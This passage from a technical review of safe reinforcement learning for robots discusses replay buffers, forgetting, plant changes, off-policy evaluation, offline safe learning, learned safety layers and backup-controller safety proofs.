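where v is the joint's velocity and a the command. Suppose every command of 10 on the cart used to change the velocity by 0.2, and now changes it by 0.1. K falls from 0.02 to 0.01, which reveals a 50% loss of strength without any fall.

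In all five runs where the motors dropped permanently to half strength, the detector placed the change one episode after it happened. Deciding whether to discard the old data was harder. A rule discarded it only if the estimated loss was at least 40% and the data's age separated old conditions from new ones well enough. The rule picked the better strategy in 19 of 24 recorded histories, but in only three of the five with the permanent drop. It also analysed each run after it had ended, using the whole history, which isn't available while a plant is still running.

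Duan and colleagues detect changes from rewards instead. They train a small network to distinguish the most recent rewards from slightly older ones, and treat success as a sign that the plant has changed. This suits a running robot whose reward depends on its speed. On the cart, every step earns a reward of 1 until the pole falls, so the detector would miss a weakening motor until the first fall.

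After a detection, their sampler compares the values of each old action before and after the change. If the difference is D, the transition gets the priority

2 / (1 + e^|D|).

An action whose value has not changed gets a priority of 1. The manoeuvre on the wet floor, whose value differs by 11, gets about 0.00003. The learner therefore keeps using old records of standing still and almost never replays old records of turns on the dry floor. This only works once the critic has learned the manoeuvre's new value, which takes some falls.

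In a simulation of a running robot with changed friction and joint damping, the method earned an average reward of 9,856 after the largest change. Ordinary prioritised replay earned 5,204, and combined experience replay, which adds the newest transition to every batch, earned 8,044. Without a change, all the samplers scored between about 11,750 and 12,000.

A rise in prediction errors is another sign of change. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026), such errors trigger further training. After one joint of a simulated walker was damaged, most performance measures were returning towards their old levels within 10,000 steps, or two minutes of simulated time. *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026) combines change detection with the removal of stale data. On two kinds of change, with three runs each, its method recovered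 faster than both a learner that simply kept training and one that started a new model from scratch.

Engineers can also keep the learned policy fixed and use an adaptive controller to compensate for changes in the plant, as with a walking robot described in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026). This avoids the problem of stale training data, but Coursey and colleagues point out that adaptive controllers usually have no memory of earlier conditions and must adjust again when those conditions return.

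### Mixing new data with old behaviour

Much of the research on replay and forgetting concerns learners that face several tasks in turn. *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known method, CLEAR, which trains on half new data and half data from the buffer. Because an older policy chose the stored actions, CLEAR corrects for the mismatch with capped importance weights similar to those in Retrace.

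CLEAR also copies its own past behaviour, a technique called *behavioural cloning*. The buffer stores the probabilities μ that the old policy gave to each action, along with the old value estimate. On replayed data, the learner pays a penalty of

Σ μ(a | s) × log(μ(a | s) / π(a | s)),

summed over the actions, when its current policy π drifts away from μ. A second penalty equals the squared difference between the old and current value estimates.

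Rolnick and colleagues trained a network on three video-game tasks, one at a time, in a repeating cycle. The table gives the average reward over all of training.

| Training | Exploring | Collecting objects | Keys and doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate network for each task | 29.2 | 8.8 | 19.9 |
| In sequence, new data only | 18.0 | 5.0 | 10.9 |
| In sequence, replay only | 31.1 | 7.5 | 13.4 |
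| In sequence, half replay without cloning | 28.7 | 7.8 | 16.6 |
| In sequence, half replay with cloning | 31.4 | 8.0 | 18.1 |

Replay removed most of the forgetting, and cloning reduced it further. A buffer of 5 million frames worked about as well as one ten times larger. The fixed share of new data also kept the learner adaptable. When Rolnick and colleagues inserted a fourth task at different points in the cycle, CLEAR learned it equally well whether it came early or late. A learner that trained only on replay learned the task less well the later it appeared, because new data made up a smaller share of the buffer.

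If half the data were new, the wet floor's share would immediately pass the threshold of one eleventh. The manoeuvre's average value would be −4.5, and the robot would learn to stand still. Rolnick and colleagues distinguish forgetting from *interference*, in which two tasks, such as driving on the left and driving on the right, demand incompatible behaviour from the same network. Their three games hardly interfered with each other. The two floors interfere completely when the state does not record which one the robot is on, and replay cannot resolve that.

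After the plant changes, cloning the old policy can preserve behaviour that has become dangerous. Suppose the old policy chose a now-dangerous manoeuvre 90% of the time and otherwise stood still. The cloning penalty is 1.76 if the current policy chooses the manoeuvre 10% of the time, but rises to 3.82 if a more cautious policy chooses it 1% of the time. The designer would have to remove this penalty from states where the old behaviour is no longer safe.

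### Choosing what to store across tasks

CLEAR does not need to know when one task ends and another begins, but its buffer still has to retain something from each of them. Isele and Cosgun (2018), in *Selective Experience Replay for Lifelong Learning*, combined a small buffer of recent data with a long-term store and compared four rules for filling the store:

- *Surprise* keeps transitions with large temporal-difference errors.
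- *Reward* keeps transitions followed by large returns, positive or negative.
- *Distribution matching* keeps a random sample of everything so far, as a reservoir does.
- *Coverage* replaces transitions that have many close neighbours, so that the store spreads over the states.

A simulated car learned to cross five kinds of intersection without traffic lights, with 10,000 training experiences on each. Collisions and timeouts counted as failures. With only a buffer of 1,000 recent transitions, the car forgot how to cross earlier intersections. Selecting which transitions to store by surprise or reward did not prevent this. Isele and Cosgun suggest that surprising transitions represent what the network has not learned, so they are a poor record of what it has learned. Selecting by distribution matching or coverage prevented catastrophic forgetting, and the car performed nearly as well as a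 learner with unlimited storage.

Distribution matching was slightly better when every intersection got equal training. Isele and Cosgun then trained the car on 2,000 experiences of a right turn, followed by 25,000 of a six-lane crossing. Only about 7% of the random sample kept by distribution matching would come from the right turn, and coverage preserved that skill better. A plant that runs normally most of the time has the same imbalance, so coverage may be better at preserving skills for rare but important conditions.

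However, the coverage rule needs a suitable measure of distance. On a version of a digit-recognition task, coverage did worse than usual, probably because such a measure was hard to choose. In the wet-floor example, dry and wet turns would be close together under a measure based only on the state, so the rule could discard records from one floor because it already had plenty from the other.

### Reusing a robot's old data

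Xie and Finn (2022), in *Lifelong Robotic Reinforcement Learning by Retaining Experiences*, kept all their old data, so they didn't have to choose what to delete. They argue that many robots are limited more by data collection time than by disk space. For each new task, their method recalculates the stored rewards with the new reward function, pretrains a policy on the old data, and then continues training on the robot.

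During this last stage, a *classifier* estimates the probability c that a transition (s, a, s′) comes from the current task. The method keeps an old transition only if

c / (1 − c) ≥ a chosen threshold.

The classifier's input includes the next state, so it can learn that the robot no longer turns cleanly on the wet floor. Suppose it gives an old record of a dry turn a probability c of 0.1 of coming from the wet floor. The ratio c/(1 − c) is then 0.11, and a threshold of 0.5 removes the record. An old record of standing still, with c at 0.5, has a ratio of 1 and stays. The share of new data in each batch also grows as the robot collects more.

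In simulation, the method learned sequences of ten valve-turning tasks and sixteen key-insertion tasks. After 50,000 steps on each task, its average success rate was 82% on the valves and 87% on the keys, compared with 59% and 52% for learning each task from scratch in the same number of steps. Training on the old data without the filter led to a worse policy. In a test on the valves, keeping only 50,000 of 500,000 old transitions, chosen by reservoir sampling, did not reduce performance.

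Xie and Finn also tested a real Franka robot arm on ten tasks, including capping a bottle and inserting a block. After 10,000 steps on each new task, the arm ended an average of 0.75 centimetres from its goal when it learned with old data, compared with 1.83 centimetres when it learned from scratch. This is good evidence that old data from a real robot can speed up learning under new conditions.

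The method trains a separate policy for each task and knows when the task changes, so its results are not evidence about forgetting. It also has a weakness on a breakable plant, because its classifier responds to any difference between old and new data, including differences in which states the policies visit. If the current policy stays away from the end of the track, the classifier may reject old records of collisions there, even though the track has not changed. An engineer could exempt such records from the filter after checking that they still hold.

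### The cheetah, the ant and the coffee mug

None of these methods was designed to meet safety constraints. Coursey and colleagues built three simulated tests that combine changing conditions with such constraints. A two-legged running robot, the cheetah, loses its front or back leg and later gets it back. A four-legged robot, the ant, loses two legs at a time. Both must stay below a speed limit, and which legs work changes every million steps. A robot arm has to close a tap, push a button and close a drawer without tipping a coffee mug in the way. Its task changes every two million steps.

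Forgetting here is the drop in reward between the end of one visit to a task and the start of the next. *Normalised forgetting* divides this drop by the learner's earlier gain in reward. If a simulated cheetah's reward rises from 0 to 2,000 in one visit and starts the next at 1,500, its normalised forgetting is 500/2,000, or 0.25.

The replay learner was a version of PPO that drew half its training data from a buffer of 5 million experiences. The table shows its results on the cheetah alongside those of other methods, averaged over five runs.

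| Method | Final reward | Normalised forgetting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,078.8 | 0.242 | 7,368.4 |
| PPO with replay | 504.9 | 0.173 | 666.7 |
| Constrained policy optimization (CPO) | 1,536.3 | 0.588 | 495.5 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631.3 | 0.180 | 393.1 |

Replay had the least forgetting and less than a tenth of plain PPO's cost. But the cheetah incurs a cost only when it exceeds its speed limit, and with replay it had barely learned to run. With all its legs intact, the replay learner earned a reward of 883 with a cost of 1,871, while Safe EWC earned 2,450 with a cost of 433. Replay therefore produced a slower robot that also broke the limit more than Safe EWC's did. Replay's low forgetting is also hard to credit, because it had learned so little. Without the back leg, it ended with an average reward of 210 and lost an average of 195 between visits.

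Replay ran out of memory before finishing the other two tests, which Coursey and colleagues attribute to the larger states. But five million transitions from the ant should fit in about 4.4 gigabytes, and their computer had 256. The failure may have more to do with how the program stored or copied the data than with replay itself.

The poor reward on the cheetah is weak evidence about off-policy replay. PPO estimates how good an action was from the rewards that followed it, and in old data those rewards depend on the later choices of an old policy. PPO also stops reinforcing a good action once the current policy is noticeably more likely to choose it than the policy that collected the data. With a common limit of 1.2 times as likely, a good action that has become 1.5 times as likely adds nothing to the policy update. An off-policy critic can learn from the same old transitions without either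 problem.

The learner also lacked CLEAR's off-policy correction and cloning penalties. Coursey and colleagues left out cloning because they expected it to slow learning further. They recommend testing replay with off-policy methods. So far, the benchmark shows only that adding old data to PPO in this way works badly.

### Safe EWC and violations at a change

The main alternative to replay in the benchmark protects the network's weights instead of storing transitions. *Elastic weight consolidation* (EWC) adds a penalty to the training loss after each task:

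Σ (λ/2) × Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

Here θᵢ is a weight in the policy network, θᵢ* is its value at the end of the earlier task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The importance Fᵢ measures how strongly the weight affected the policy's choices on that task. With λ = 10, moving a weight by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the loss if its importance is 2, but only 0.001 if its importance is 0.02.

Safe EWC, which Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas introduced in 2025, also subtracts five times the safety cost from the reward. It doesn't need a buffer of old transitions, so it doesn't train on outdated next states. However, it can still keep the policy close to behavior that suited the old plant, and it requires knowing when the task changes.

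On the ant, Safe EWC earned about the same reward as CPO with roughly a third of the cost. The arm was much harder. Plain PPO completed 89% of its tasks with a total cost of 112,210, while Safe EWC completed 14% with a cost of 25,014. The method with the lowest cost, 18,057, completed 1%. An arm that rarely reaches its goal has fewer chances to knock over the mug, just as a slow cheetah has fewer chances to exceed its speed limit.

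All the methods had more violations just after a task change, although the safety limits stayed the same. When the arm switched from the tap to the button, CPO's violations rose sharply. They rose again when the button task returned, so the earlier experience had not prevented a second spike. Safe EWC avoided these spikes, but its success rate was much lower.

Coursey and colleagues also tried a version of EWC that lets the weights associated with past violations change more freely. On the cheetah, this reduced forgetting slightly but left the cost at 6,294, close to that of ordinary EWC. They suggest, but did not test, using replay to rehearse safety-critical states. Even if this works, rehearsing old states cannot prepare a learner for a danger that first appears when the plant changes. The learner must gather new data before it can adapt, and the spikes occur in that period.

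### Adapting a simulated policy to a real robot

The move from a simulator to a real machine is also a change of plant, and an engineer knows when it happens. In *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied this change on a KUKA robot arm. They trained a policy in a simulator that varied the joints' stiffness and damping and added noise to the measurements. They also trained a critic to predict safety costs. As the policy adapted to the real arm, elastic weight consolidation (EWC) kept it close to the version trained in simulation.

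This method keeps simulator runs in a replay buffer but uses them only to calculate how important each weight is. The policy does not train on simulated transitions once it is on the real arm. This preserves some of the policy's general skill without mixing data from two plants in one batch.

The arm had to reach four targets while keeping two joints within their limits. It trained on one target at a time, for 100 episodes each. When the learner optimised only the reward, it learned to speed up, overshot the target and hit the joint limits, and it did not recover. When it also optimised safety, the average cost fell to a limit ten times stricter than the simulator's. Without EWC, the safe learner adapted faster but became worse at the targets it was not training on. Only safety training combined with EWC improved the total of reward and cost across all four targets.

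In a second experiment, the task was to grasp a small box. After 100 practice episodes with the box in one position, the success rate on the real arm rose from 20% to 60%, and the collision cost fell to zero. The results come from five training runs, and every success rate is a multiple of 20%, which would fit a single test grasp per run. In that case, the number of successful grasps rose from one to three.

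Josifovski and colleagues assume that the real arm stays within the range of conditions covered by the simulator, and their method cannot detect when the arm leaves that range. The learned safety critic also does not guarantee safety during adaptation. In their tests, the policy from the simulator reached the joint limits on some targets before it had adapted.

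## Whether stored data can show that a policy is safe

Suppose the cart has run for a day, and its buffer holds a million transitions without a single violation. It is tempting to reason as follows:

1. The buffer contains a great many steps and no violation.
2. Those steps resemble what the present policy will meet.
3. The plant has not changed.
4. So the present policy is safe.

If a replay buffer overwrites its oldest entries, the absence of violations in it shows only that none occurred recently. At 50 steps a second, a buffer of a million transitions covers the last five and a half hours, so it would hold no record of the cart crashing before then. An engineer who wants evidence of safety needs a separate log that keeps every violation.

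A recorded step can be within the limits and still lead toward a crash. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* points out that if something always intervenes before a violation, the recording ends in a state that looks safe.

If a backup controller was running during data collection, the absence of violations is evidence about the learner and the backup controller together. The learner might have proposed a disastrous action every ten seconds, and the buffer would still contain no violations if the backup controller overrode each one.

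The second premise fails for a learner that is still training. Its policy changes with every update, so nearly all the stored steps come from older policies or from the backup controller. The third premise needs separate evidence, because transitions stored before a change contain no sign of that change.

### How many clean runs are enough

An engineer can avoid most of these problems by freezing the policy and testing it. Suppose it fails in a fraction p of episodes. The chance of n independent episodes without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that the test leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

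p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The table applies this to the 15-second episodes that Cao and colleagues and Mao and colleagues used on their walking robots.

| Episodes without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Robot time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 15 seconds |
| 20 | 14% | 5 minutes |
| 300 | 1% | 1 hour 15 minutes |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 12 hours 30 minutes |

One failure in 3,000 episodes would raise the last limit from 0.1% to about 0.16%. The approximation is good for more than about 20 episodes. The limit holds only if future episodes resemble the tested ones, so 3,000 starts from the same spot on the same floor provide little evidence about other floors.

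Both robots learned for 20 episodes, but their policies changed during that time, so the final policies had hardly been tested.

Counting time steps as trials is also wrong. At 30 steps a second, 20 episodes contain 9,000 steps, and 3/9,000 is only 0.03%. Even if every step carried the same independent risk, a 0.03% risk per step would add up to 14% over an episode of 450 steps, the figure in the table. But the steps are not independent. Suppose a robot always falls on one kind of floor in five and never on the others. A five-minute run on a floor chosen at random has an 80% chance of ending without a fall. All 9,000 of its steps come from one floor, and another hour there would add no information about the others.

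### Testing the learner on its own

Cao and colleagues switched off the backup controller in the last of their 20 episodes, and the robot stayed safe. By the formula above, one episode without a failure rules out only failure rates over 95%, but it shows that the robot can walk for 15 seconds without the backup controller.

Mao and colleagues switched theirs off in both the first and the twentieth episode. Such a comparison is suggestive, but even a fall in the first episode and none in the twentieth would be weak evidence of improvement, because a policy that never improved and fell half the time would produce that result one time in four.

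A safer way to collect evidence about the learner is to leave the backup controller on and count takeovers. Until the first takeover, the plant moves as it would without protection. If the trigger works, the learner can't cause a violation without first crossing the takeover threshold. The rate of episodes with a takeover is therefore an upper limit on the rate at which the learner would fail alone. With a frozen policy, 300 episodes without a takeover would put the learner's own failure rate below about 1%. The limit is pessimistic because the learner might have recovered on its own from some of the states that triggered a takeover.

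### Judging a new policy from old runs

Twelve hours of testing for each new policy is expensive, so engineers would like to reuse runs that an older policy produced. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates how one policy would perform from data that another policy collected. The classic method gives each recorded run a weight,

w = ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρ_H,

where ρₜ is the importance weight π/μ of the action at step t, with the new policy as π and the old one as μ, and H is the number of steps. To estimate the failure rate, the engineer adds up the weights of the runs that failed and divides by the total number of runs.

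If no recorded run failed, this estimate is zero for any new policy, because there are no weights to add. Even a policy that drives the cart straight off its track would get an estimated failure rate of zero. The method only reweights recorded failures, so it can't account for failures that are missing from the data.

With failures in the data, the product of weights makes the estimate highly variable, as it does for multi-step returns. Suppose the squared ratio ρ² averages 1.1 at every step. Over 100 steps, the average squared weight is

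1.1¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13,800.

The 13,800 recorded runs then give roughly as much information as one new run, and 100 steps take only two seconds on the cart. This can happen even when the policies differ only slightly. If both add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to a motor command on a scale from −1 to 1, a difference of 0.06 between their average commands is enough.

*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) named this the *curse of horizon*. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) notes that, under some additional assumptions, the variance must grow at least exponentially with the number of steps. According to *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025), on problems with many states, the amount of data needed grows exponentially for any method that makes no further assumptions.

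Several methods reduce the variance but have drawbacks. Capping the weights is the simplest, but it biases the estimate. *Per-decision* weighting multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to that step, because later actions can't have influenced it. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, found that this doesn't always reduce the variance over a finite number of steps, and they give conditions under which it does.

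*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* avoids the long product by weighting single steps. If the new policy would spend 2% of its time near the end of the track and the old one spent 1%, each recorded step there counts double. The length of a run then no longer matters. But the method needs an estimate of how often the new policy would visit each state, which is difficult to get without a model of the plant. The old policy must also have visited every state the new one will visit. Liu and colleagues found that this kind of weighting isn't guaranteed to reduce variance over finite runs either. The result is an average over steps, so it suits a soft limit on expected cost better than a rule that the cart must never leave its track.

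All of these weights require the old policy's action probabilities. A laboratory can store them, but Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) point out in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* that industrial logs usually come from human operators or complicated software, whose behaviour is hard to describe mathematically.

### Learning a safe policy from recorded data

*Offline safe reinforcement learning* trains the policy itself using only recorded data. Its results are a good test of the argument that a clean record shows a policy is safe, because researchers can choose the record and then run the policy in a simulator.

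*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) gives the usual formulation, a soft limit on expected cost plus a requirement that the policy's behaviour stay close to the data. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the limit to zero. Since costs are never negative, an expected cost of zero rules out violations, which makes the constraint hard in theory. However, the learner still has to estimate from its data whether the cost is zero.

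*Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) compared methods on fifteen simulated tasks in which robots had to stay below a speed limit or avoid hazards. A policy counted as safe if its average cost per episode was at most 20 or 25, depending on the task.

| Method | Safety information used | Safe tasks out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | A cost for every transition | 5 |
| CPQ | A cost for every transition | 4 |
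| COptiDICE | A cost for every transition | 2 |
| Copying only the runs within budget | A label for every run | 12 |
| Haroon and Fleming's filter | Comparisons of short clips and 200 labelled runs | 12 |

Like the single-step weights, COptiDICE corrects for differences in how often policies visit states. Its poor result agrees with *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026), which says that such methods have not performed strongly on safe offline benchmarks despite their theoretical appeal.

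The two best methods select whole runs and train a policy to imitate them. A policy trained only on runs within budget still exceeded the budget on three tasks. On one of them, a swimming robot, the average cost was about 37 against a budget of 20. Haroon and Fleming attribute this to imitation errors and to training runs that had only just stayed within budget. On a plant, a small error in copying an action leads to a slightly different state, where the next error may be larger.

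Haroon and Fleming's own method comes with a statistical guarantee, but it covers the training set, not the policy. With the settings they used, the chance of certifying a selection in which more than a quarter of the runs are unsafe is at most 10%. The method issues no certificate when it can't meet this standard, and it issued certificates on only four of the fifteen tasks. To assess the safety of the finished policies, Haroon and Fleming had to run them. They used the Clopper–Pearson method, which extends the calculation above to tests with some failures. Pooled over all fifteen tasks, the results gave an upper bound of 22% on the chance of exceeding the budget in an episode, compared with 63% for policies that imitated all the data.

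*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* tested the harder case, in which the data contain not even single violations, by removing every unsafe transition from the recordings for 17 simulated tasks. Six existing methods each produced safe policies on between zero and three of the tasks. Like a safety critic trained without examples of failure, these methods could not distinguish safe states from states from which a violation was unavoidable.

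The proposed remedy adds knowledge from outside the recordings. A large language model turns a written description of the constraint into a deliberately cautious cost function, which the researchers check against 100 unsafe examples they held back. A model of the plant, learned from the safe data, then generates the violations missing from the recordings. With these additions, three of the existing methods became safe on 8, 12 and 15 of the 17 tasks, but the most successful combination also reduced reward from 0.50 to 0.14 on a normalised scale. "Safe" again meant an average cost below a small positive limit, so even these policies sometimes violated their constraints.

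### Safety layers learned from logs

Instead of training a whole policy to be safe, an engineer can use the log to learn a filter that corrects unsafe actions. The method of Dalal and colleagues is an early and very simple example. It predicts how a *safety signal* c, such as a temperature, will respond to an action:

c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s) × a.

A small neural network outputs the sensitivity g(s). It trains on single stored transitions, so nobody needs to know which policy produced them. If the predicted signal exceeds its limit C, the *safety layer* makes the smallest correction that brings it back:

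a* = a − λ × g(s), where λ = (c(s) + g(s) × a − C) / g(s)².

For example, suppose a cooling unit serves a room at 26.8 °C, with a limit of 27 °C. To save power, the learner's initial action is to cut the fan speed by 10 points. The network estimates that each point of fan speed lowers the temperature at the next step by 0.05 °C, so the predicted temperature is 26.8 + 10 × 0.05 = 27.3 °C, which is 0.3 °C over the limit. This gives λ = 0.3/0.05² = 120 and a corrected action of −10 + 120 × 0.05 = −4, a cut of 4 points, which brings the predicted temperature to exactly 27 °C.

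Dalal and colleagues trained the safety layer's network on 1,000 episodes of random actions for each of four simulated tasks. In two tasks a ball had to follow a target inside a box, and in the other two a spaceship had to reach a target without touching the walls. Over ten training runs per task, DDPG with the safety layer never violated a constraint. DDPG without it often did, as did a version penalized near the boundary. On the spaceship tasks, only the learner with the safety layer found a good policy, because the others kept crashing before they reached the target.

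This result is impressive for a network with ten hidden units, but it depends on conditions that suited the tasks. The formula assumes that only one constraint matters at a time and that a correction within a few steps can always prevent a violation. It also predicts no change when the action is zero, so it doesn't account for a cart coasting towards the end of its track. Dalal and colleagues allow for inertia by placing the limit some distance inside the real boundary, and an engineer has to decide how much distance is enough.

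The choice of training data mattered more than how closely the network fit it. When Dalal and colleagues used one random action throughout each episode instead of a new one at every step, the network predicted its data more accurately, but the safety layer worked less well. Clean records from a good controller can have the same problem. If the fans always ran at the same speed when the room was at 26.8 °C, the log can't show what a different speed would have done. A low prediction error on such a log is therefore weak evidence that the network can predict the effects of the corrections the layer will have to make.

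The layer cannot detect its own errors in conditions its data do not cover. Suppose a second cooling unit fails, and each point of fan speed now changes the temperature by 0.10 degrees. The layer still allows a cut of 4 points, and the room reaches 27.2 degrees. Further training during operation could eventually correct the layer's estimate of this sensitivity. Such training brought no benefit in Dalal and colleagues' experiments, but their simulated plants did not change.

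Later methods address some of these weaknesses. *V-OCBF* (Tayal, 2025) also learns a safety filter from recordings without a model of the plant. It carries information about danger back over many steps, and its training avoids relying on actions missing from the data. In several case studies, it led to substantially fewer violations than the methods it was compared with. Krasowski and colleagues classify Dalal and colleagues' safety layer among methods with probabilistic guarantees, which sometimes fail to detect an unsafe action.

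### Where hard guarantees come from

According to Krasowski and colleagues, a hard guarantee requires a model that covers everything the real plant might do, allowing for disturbances and the model's own errors. The model may be much simpler than the plant as long as it includes too much possible behavior rather than too little. They say provably safe reinforcement learning is not applicable where no such model exists.

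The backup controllers of Cao and colleagues and Mao and colleagues get their guarantees in this way. At takeover, the backup controller picks a target state closer to the centre. Let e be the difference between the present state and that target. Both systems describe the plant as

next e = A × e + B × a + h(e),

where the matrices A and B come from physics and h is the *mismatch*, everything that the physical model leaves out. The controller's action is a fixed matrix times e. A solver computes that matrix, together with a matrix P that measures distance from the target as W = eᵀPe. If the solver finds no suitable matrices, there is no guarantee.

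Cao and colleagues assume that the mismatch can't change too quickly from one state to another. For any two states near the target, the squared difference in mismatch may be at most κ times the squared distance between the states. Their theorem then has two conclusions:

- W shrinks by at least a fixed factor β at every step. With β = 0.9, it falls to 35% of its starting value in ten steps.
- The region in which the backup controller operates lies inside the safety envelope, provided the takeover threshold and the target satisfy a further inequality.

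As written, the assumption allows a constant mismatch, such as the steady pull of a sloping floor. A constant mismatch would push the plant away from the target even after it arrives, so W could not shrink at every step. The first conclusion therefore also requires the mismatch to be zero at the target.

Mao and colleagues assume instead that the mismatch has a maximum size, hᵀPh ≤ κ, throughout a *patch* of states around the target. This does allow a constant pull. Their theorem states that the backup controller keeps the plant within its safety limits, uses only permitted actions and eventually returns the plant to the learner's region. The central step of the proof is the inequality

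next W < αW + (1 + 1/φ) × κ,

where α and φ are design settings. With the values for the real robot, α = 0.9, φ = 0.15 and κ = 0.01, the last term is 0.077. A plant that starts with W at 1 or less stays there, since 0.9 + 0.077 is below 1, and W eventually settles at 0.77 or less. If the true mismatch is twice as large in these units, with κ = 0.02, the sum is 1.05 and the proof no longer keeps the plant inside.

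The theorem also requires the patch to contain the state at which the backup controller takes over. Mao and colleagues say their settings for the real robot satisfy all the conditions, but the printed values don't satisfy this one. The learner's region extends to 0.6 of each limit, and the target lies 0.3 times as far out as the takeover state. The distance between them is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 of the limit, while the patch reaches only 0.3 in each direction. This may be a misprint. Anyone who builds such a controller should recheck the conditions with the values it actually uses.

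Neither proof uses a replay buffer, a critic or the learner's policy, so both theorems would still hold if an engineer emptied the buffer or filled it with nonsense. The learner would then propose worse actions, and the backup controller would take over more often. If the mismatch is too large, neither theorem holds, even with a perfect buffer.

Mao and colleagues tested their backup controller on rough ground covered with stones. The controller could not keep the robot safe with a fixed physical model, but when it updated the model from the robot's current state, the robot stayed safe and even withstood sudden kicks.

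### Measuring the mismatch from data

A defender of stored data can reply that the mismatch is itself something one can measure. Every transition recorded under the backup controller provides a measurement, because

h ≈ next e − A × e − B × a,

and everything on the right is in the log or the model. Mao and colleagues do this while the plant is running. When the measured mismatch exceeds the assumed limit, the backup controller adds a compensating action to bring the plant back within the assumption. As printed, their formula gives this action the same direction as the mismatch, which would double the error instead of cancelling it, so the sign needs checking before anyone uses it.

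The reply is good, and it lets stored transitions support a safety argument. But the measurement arrives one step after the mismatch has acted on the plant, which may be too late when the mismatch comes from a kick or an icy surface. The available motors also limit what a compensating action can do. The cart has one motor and four state variables, so it can't cancel every error. And the theorem requires the limit to hold at every state in the patch, while the measurements cover only the states that the plant has visited.

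Estimating κ from a log gives only a probabilistic guarantee, which again depends on the number of independent measurements. If 3,000 independent measurements all lie below a proposed limit, then at 95% confidence up to about 0.1% of future measurements under the same conditions may exceed it. At 30 steps a second, that allows an average of one measurement above the limit every 33 seconds of backup control. A log of consecutive steps also contains far fewer independent measurements than entries.

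Stored data are much better at refuting the assumption that the mismatch never exceeds κ than at confirming it. One reliable transition with a mismatch above κ refutes it, and a program can search a million stored transitions in seconds.
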